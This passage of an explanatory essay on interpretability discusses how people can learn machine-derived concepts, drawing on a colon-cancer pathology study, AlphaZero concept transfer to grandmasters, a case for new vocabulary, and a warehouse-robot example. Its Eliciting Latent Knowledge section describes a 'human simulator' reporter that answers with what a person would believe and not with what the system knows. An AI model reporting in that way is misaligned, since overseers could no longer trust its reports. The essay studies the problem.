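The best evidence that people can apply such a category without the machine also comes from the tumour research. In *Pathologist Validation of a Machine Learning–Derived Feature for Colon Cancer Risk Stratification* (2023), L'Imperio, Wulczyn and colleagues had two pathologists study example patches and practise on some archived cases. The pathologists then separately scored 258 tumours through an ordinary microscope, without knowing the patients' outcomes.

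In 90% of cases, the two pathologists agreed on whether the feature was widespread. They would have agreed in about 68% by chance, which gives a κ of 0.69 (0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement). When choosing among four grades, they agreed in 72% of cases. Patients with the widespread form died at 1.87 times the rate of those without the feature, after adjustment for cancer stage (95% interval 1.23–2.85), so the category kept its predictive value when people applied it. However, both pathologists had co-written the study and trained together, so others might agree less.

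Chess is a harder test, because the concepts are difficult to put into words. Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, extracted concepts from AlphaZero, a program that learned chess by playing against itself. They compared the line of play that AlphaZero preferred with a worse one it had considered, and looked for a vector $v$ that satisfies

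$$\min\|v\|_1\quad\text{such that}\quad v\cdot z_t^{+}\ge v\cdot z_t^{-}\quad\text{for all }t\le T$$

Here $z_t^{+}$ and $z_t^{-}$ are the activations $t$ moves into the preferred line and the worse line. Minimising $\|v\|_1$, the sum of the absolute values of the entries of $v$, keeps most of the entries at zero.

The researchers kept a concept only if a weaker version of AlphaZero could learn it from examples and use it in new positions. This test eliminated 97.6% of the candidates. They then dropped 27.1% of the rest because AlphaZero's games did not consistently account for them better than human games did.

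Four grandmasters, all current or former world champions, each solved puzzles for three or four concepts. They then studied AlphaZero's solutions and tried new puzzles based on the same concepts. They never received names for the concepts.

| Grandmaster | Solved before | Solved after |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |
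| Total | 13 of 52 | 24 of 51 |

In one puzzle, AlphaZero moves a bishop to provoke a pawn advance, which weakens the opponent's king enough to justify giving up the queen a few moves later. The grandmaster who studied the concept behind this puzzle solved none of its four puzzles before studying it and two of four afterwards.

Results improved for 8 of the 13 concepts, stayed the same for 3 and worsened for 2. The average gain was 0.85 puzzles per concept. The reported standard error of 0.12 looks too small, because this pattern of gains and losses implies a standard error of at least about 0.3 if each concept counts as one observation. The average gain would still be more than twice that.

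A bigger weakness is that no control group of players studied unrelated AlphaZero games. As Schut and colleagues acknowledge, the grandmasters may simply have learned to look for more surprising moves. The researchers did include such a control when they taught the weaker program, which learned more from examples of a concept than from random positions.

The chess result may not carry over to robots. A grandmaster and AlphaZero have the same complete view of the board, while an operator may be unable to perceive what a robot's sensor measures. Examples won't teach people to judge total light if their eyes keep adapting to it. The chess concepts had also passed a test of teachability, whereas a developer has to deal with any feature that affects the robot, teachable or not. AlphaZero plays better than any person, so its concepts are probably worth learning, but a robot's strange feature may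 be an accident of its training data.

### Whether machine concepts need new words

Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim argue in *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary* (2025) that people need new words for the concepts machines use, because people and machines divide up the world differently, even where they seem to share a concept. Existing words hide this difference. For example, researchers gave the name "sentiment neuron" to a neuron that tracked whether a text was positive or negative, which encourages people to assume that it matches their own idea of sentiment. A new word would remind them that it may not. It would also be short enough to use in sentences, and could describe the system at a useful level of detail, between single neurons and overall behaviour.

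As a demonstration, Hewitt and colleagues added new words to a language model and trained only the numbers that represent those words. One word controls the length of the model's answers, and another stands for what the model itself treats as a good answer.

Hewitt and colleagues argue that systems with superhuman abilities will probably widen the gap between machine and human concepts, in reply to the objection that the two will come to match as models improve. The evidence from chess is mixed. *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero* reports that many human concepts can be read from the program's activations, although it never saw a human game. *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess* (Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues, 2025) reports that, in another strong chess network, human concepts were found with up to 85% accuracy in the early layers but only 50–65%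 in the deeper ones.

Another objection is that a long enough description in existing words can replace a new word. Hewitt and colleagues accept that this may be possible but consider such descriptions too cumbersome, as if people had to define a house every time they mentioned one. The human studies partly support the objection, because the pathologists' new term is a short label for a description in familiar words, and the grandmasters learned from examples without any word. A new word seems most useful for talking about a category that people have already learned by other means.

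A word that a model can use may still mean nothing to people. To find out, researchers have to take the machine away. *Ultra Strong Machine Learning* (2025) compares people who studied only examples with people who studied a machine's explanation. If their average scores on new cases are $\tau_h$ and $\tau_{ex}$, the explanation has helped only if

$$\tau_{ex}-\tau_h>0$$

The study concludes that explanations written by language models are not yet good enough to teach people the strategy it tested. A quicker check is to show people several images of one concept and one image that doesn't belong, then ask them to pick the odd one out, as *Towards Better Generalization and Interpretability in Unsupervised Concept-Based Models* (2025) did with 72 people.

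The warehouse developers could coin the word "overlit" for light of 600 lux or more. Operators who judged this by eye would make mistakes whenever they came in from outside. They could apply the word correctly with a light meter beside the robot, but then the phrase "600 lux or more" would work just as well.

### The worry that a translation may be wrong

A match between a feature and a word can also pass every test that people know how to run and still be wrong. *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) explains this with an imaginary AI that guards a diamond. One part of the AI predicts what the security camera will show. Another part, the *reporter*, answers questions such as whether the diamond is still in the room. People train the reporter on cases where they are sure of the answer.

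Two different reporters would get a perfect score in training. A *direct translator* converts the AI's own information about the diamond into an answer, while a *human simulator* predicts what a person watching the video would believe. Their answers differ only when the video misleads people, for instance because a thief has tampered with the camera.

Suppose people label a warehouse robot's camera frames "aisle clear" or "aisle blocked", and glare sometimes hides a person standing in the aisle. The labellers mark those frames "clear", although the robot's laser scanner has detected the person. A classifier trained on these labels may learn "looks clear to a labeller", and testing it on held-out frames labelled the same way would wrongly suggest that it had learned "aisle clear".

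The developers could fix this by labelling the frames from the scanner data. Christiano and colleagues consider more ambitious versions of this fix, including using AI assistants to help people understand what the system has learned. They worry that training may give a network useful knowledge with far less work than people would need to understand it. In the worst case, which they call an *ontology mismatch*, the best predictive model might contain nothing that corresponds simply to "diamond".

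They also considered favouring simpler reporters, because looking up an answer should be easier than simulating a person. But if the AI's model of the world is much larger than a person's, translating from it could be more complicated than simulating the person.

These arguments don't establish how likely such failures are. Christiano and colleagues reject a training method as soon as they can describe one plausible case in which it fails. They also see some reason for hope, since people who could inspect the AI's model might recognise the right translation once they found it. They could not say whether ontology mismatch made up 50% or 5% of the remaining difficulty. The human concepts in AlphaZero suggest that a machine's description of the world need not be entirely foreign, but they don't show how to get an honest answer from the machine. EleutherAI's *Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, a later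 research project on the problem, notes that the most common approach is still some variation on asking the model what it thinks.

The problem is milder for a warehouse robot than for the systems Christiano and colleagues consider, because developers can usually install another sensor to check. It becomes serious when a system's features carry information that no available instrument or expert can confirm.

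### Keeping the feature as an alarm or training it away

If no description fits the feature, the developers can still use it without claiming to know what it means. They could record its range in successful episodes and have the robot slow down or call an operator whenever the feature leaves that range. This avoids giving the operator a wrong reason, and it could catch hazards nobody thought to list, such as a new floodlight.

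An alarm that goes off whenever the feature leaves its usual range doesn't tell the operator what to fix. If sunlight pushes the feature out of range on 60 days a year and causes trouble on three of them, the alarm is unnecessary on the other 57. Operators would probably start ignoring it or invent an explanation, such as "it goes off when forklifts come in", which would be an untested name for the feature. The alarm also misses any failure in which the feature stays within its usual range.

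Retraining makes most sense when the feature reflects an accident of the data. One of the ten groups that Wulczyn and colleagues chose to explain their system's scores consisted partly of out-of-focus images. Its link to the scores was clear in one set of patients ($p<0.001$) but not in a later one ($p=0.19$). Focus depends on the equipment, so it is a poor basis for predicting how long a patient will live.

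In the warehouse, the people who demonstrated the task may have slowed down for forklifts, which mostly came in when the door was open and the building was bright. The developers could record new demonstrations in which light and forklifts vary independently, so that light no longer predicts when to slow down. Setting the feature to zero might not work, because other features may carry the same information. After retraining the robot, the developers should switch the lamps on and off without changing anything else, and check that its speed stays the same.

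Removing the feature could make the robot less safe. If strong light washes out the camera image, slowing down protects people the robot can't see, and a robot retrained to ignore the light would drive towards them at full speed. Before removing the feature, the developers should measure how often the camera misses obstacles at each light level, using the laser scanner as a reference. If the miss rate is the same at every level, they can train the feature away and let the robot respond directly to the forklifts. If the camera misses more obstacles in strong light, the robot should keep slowing down there until they have fixed the camera.
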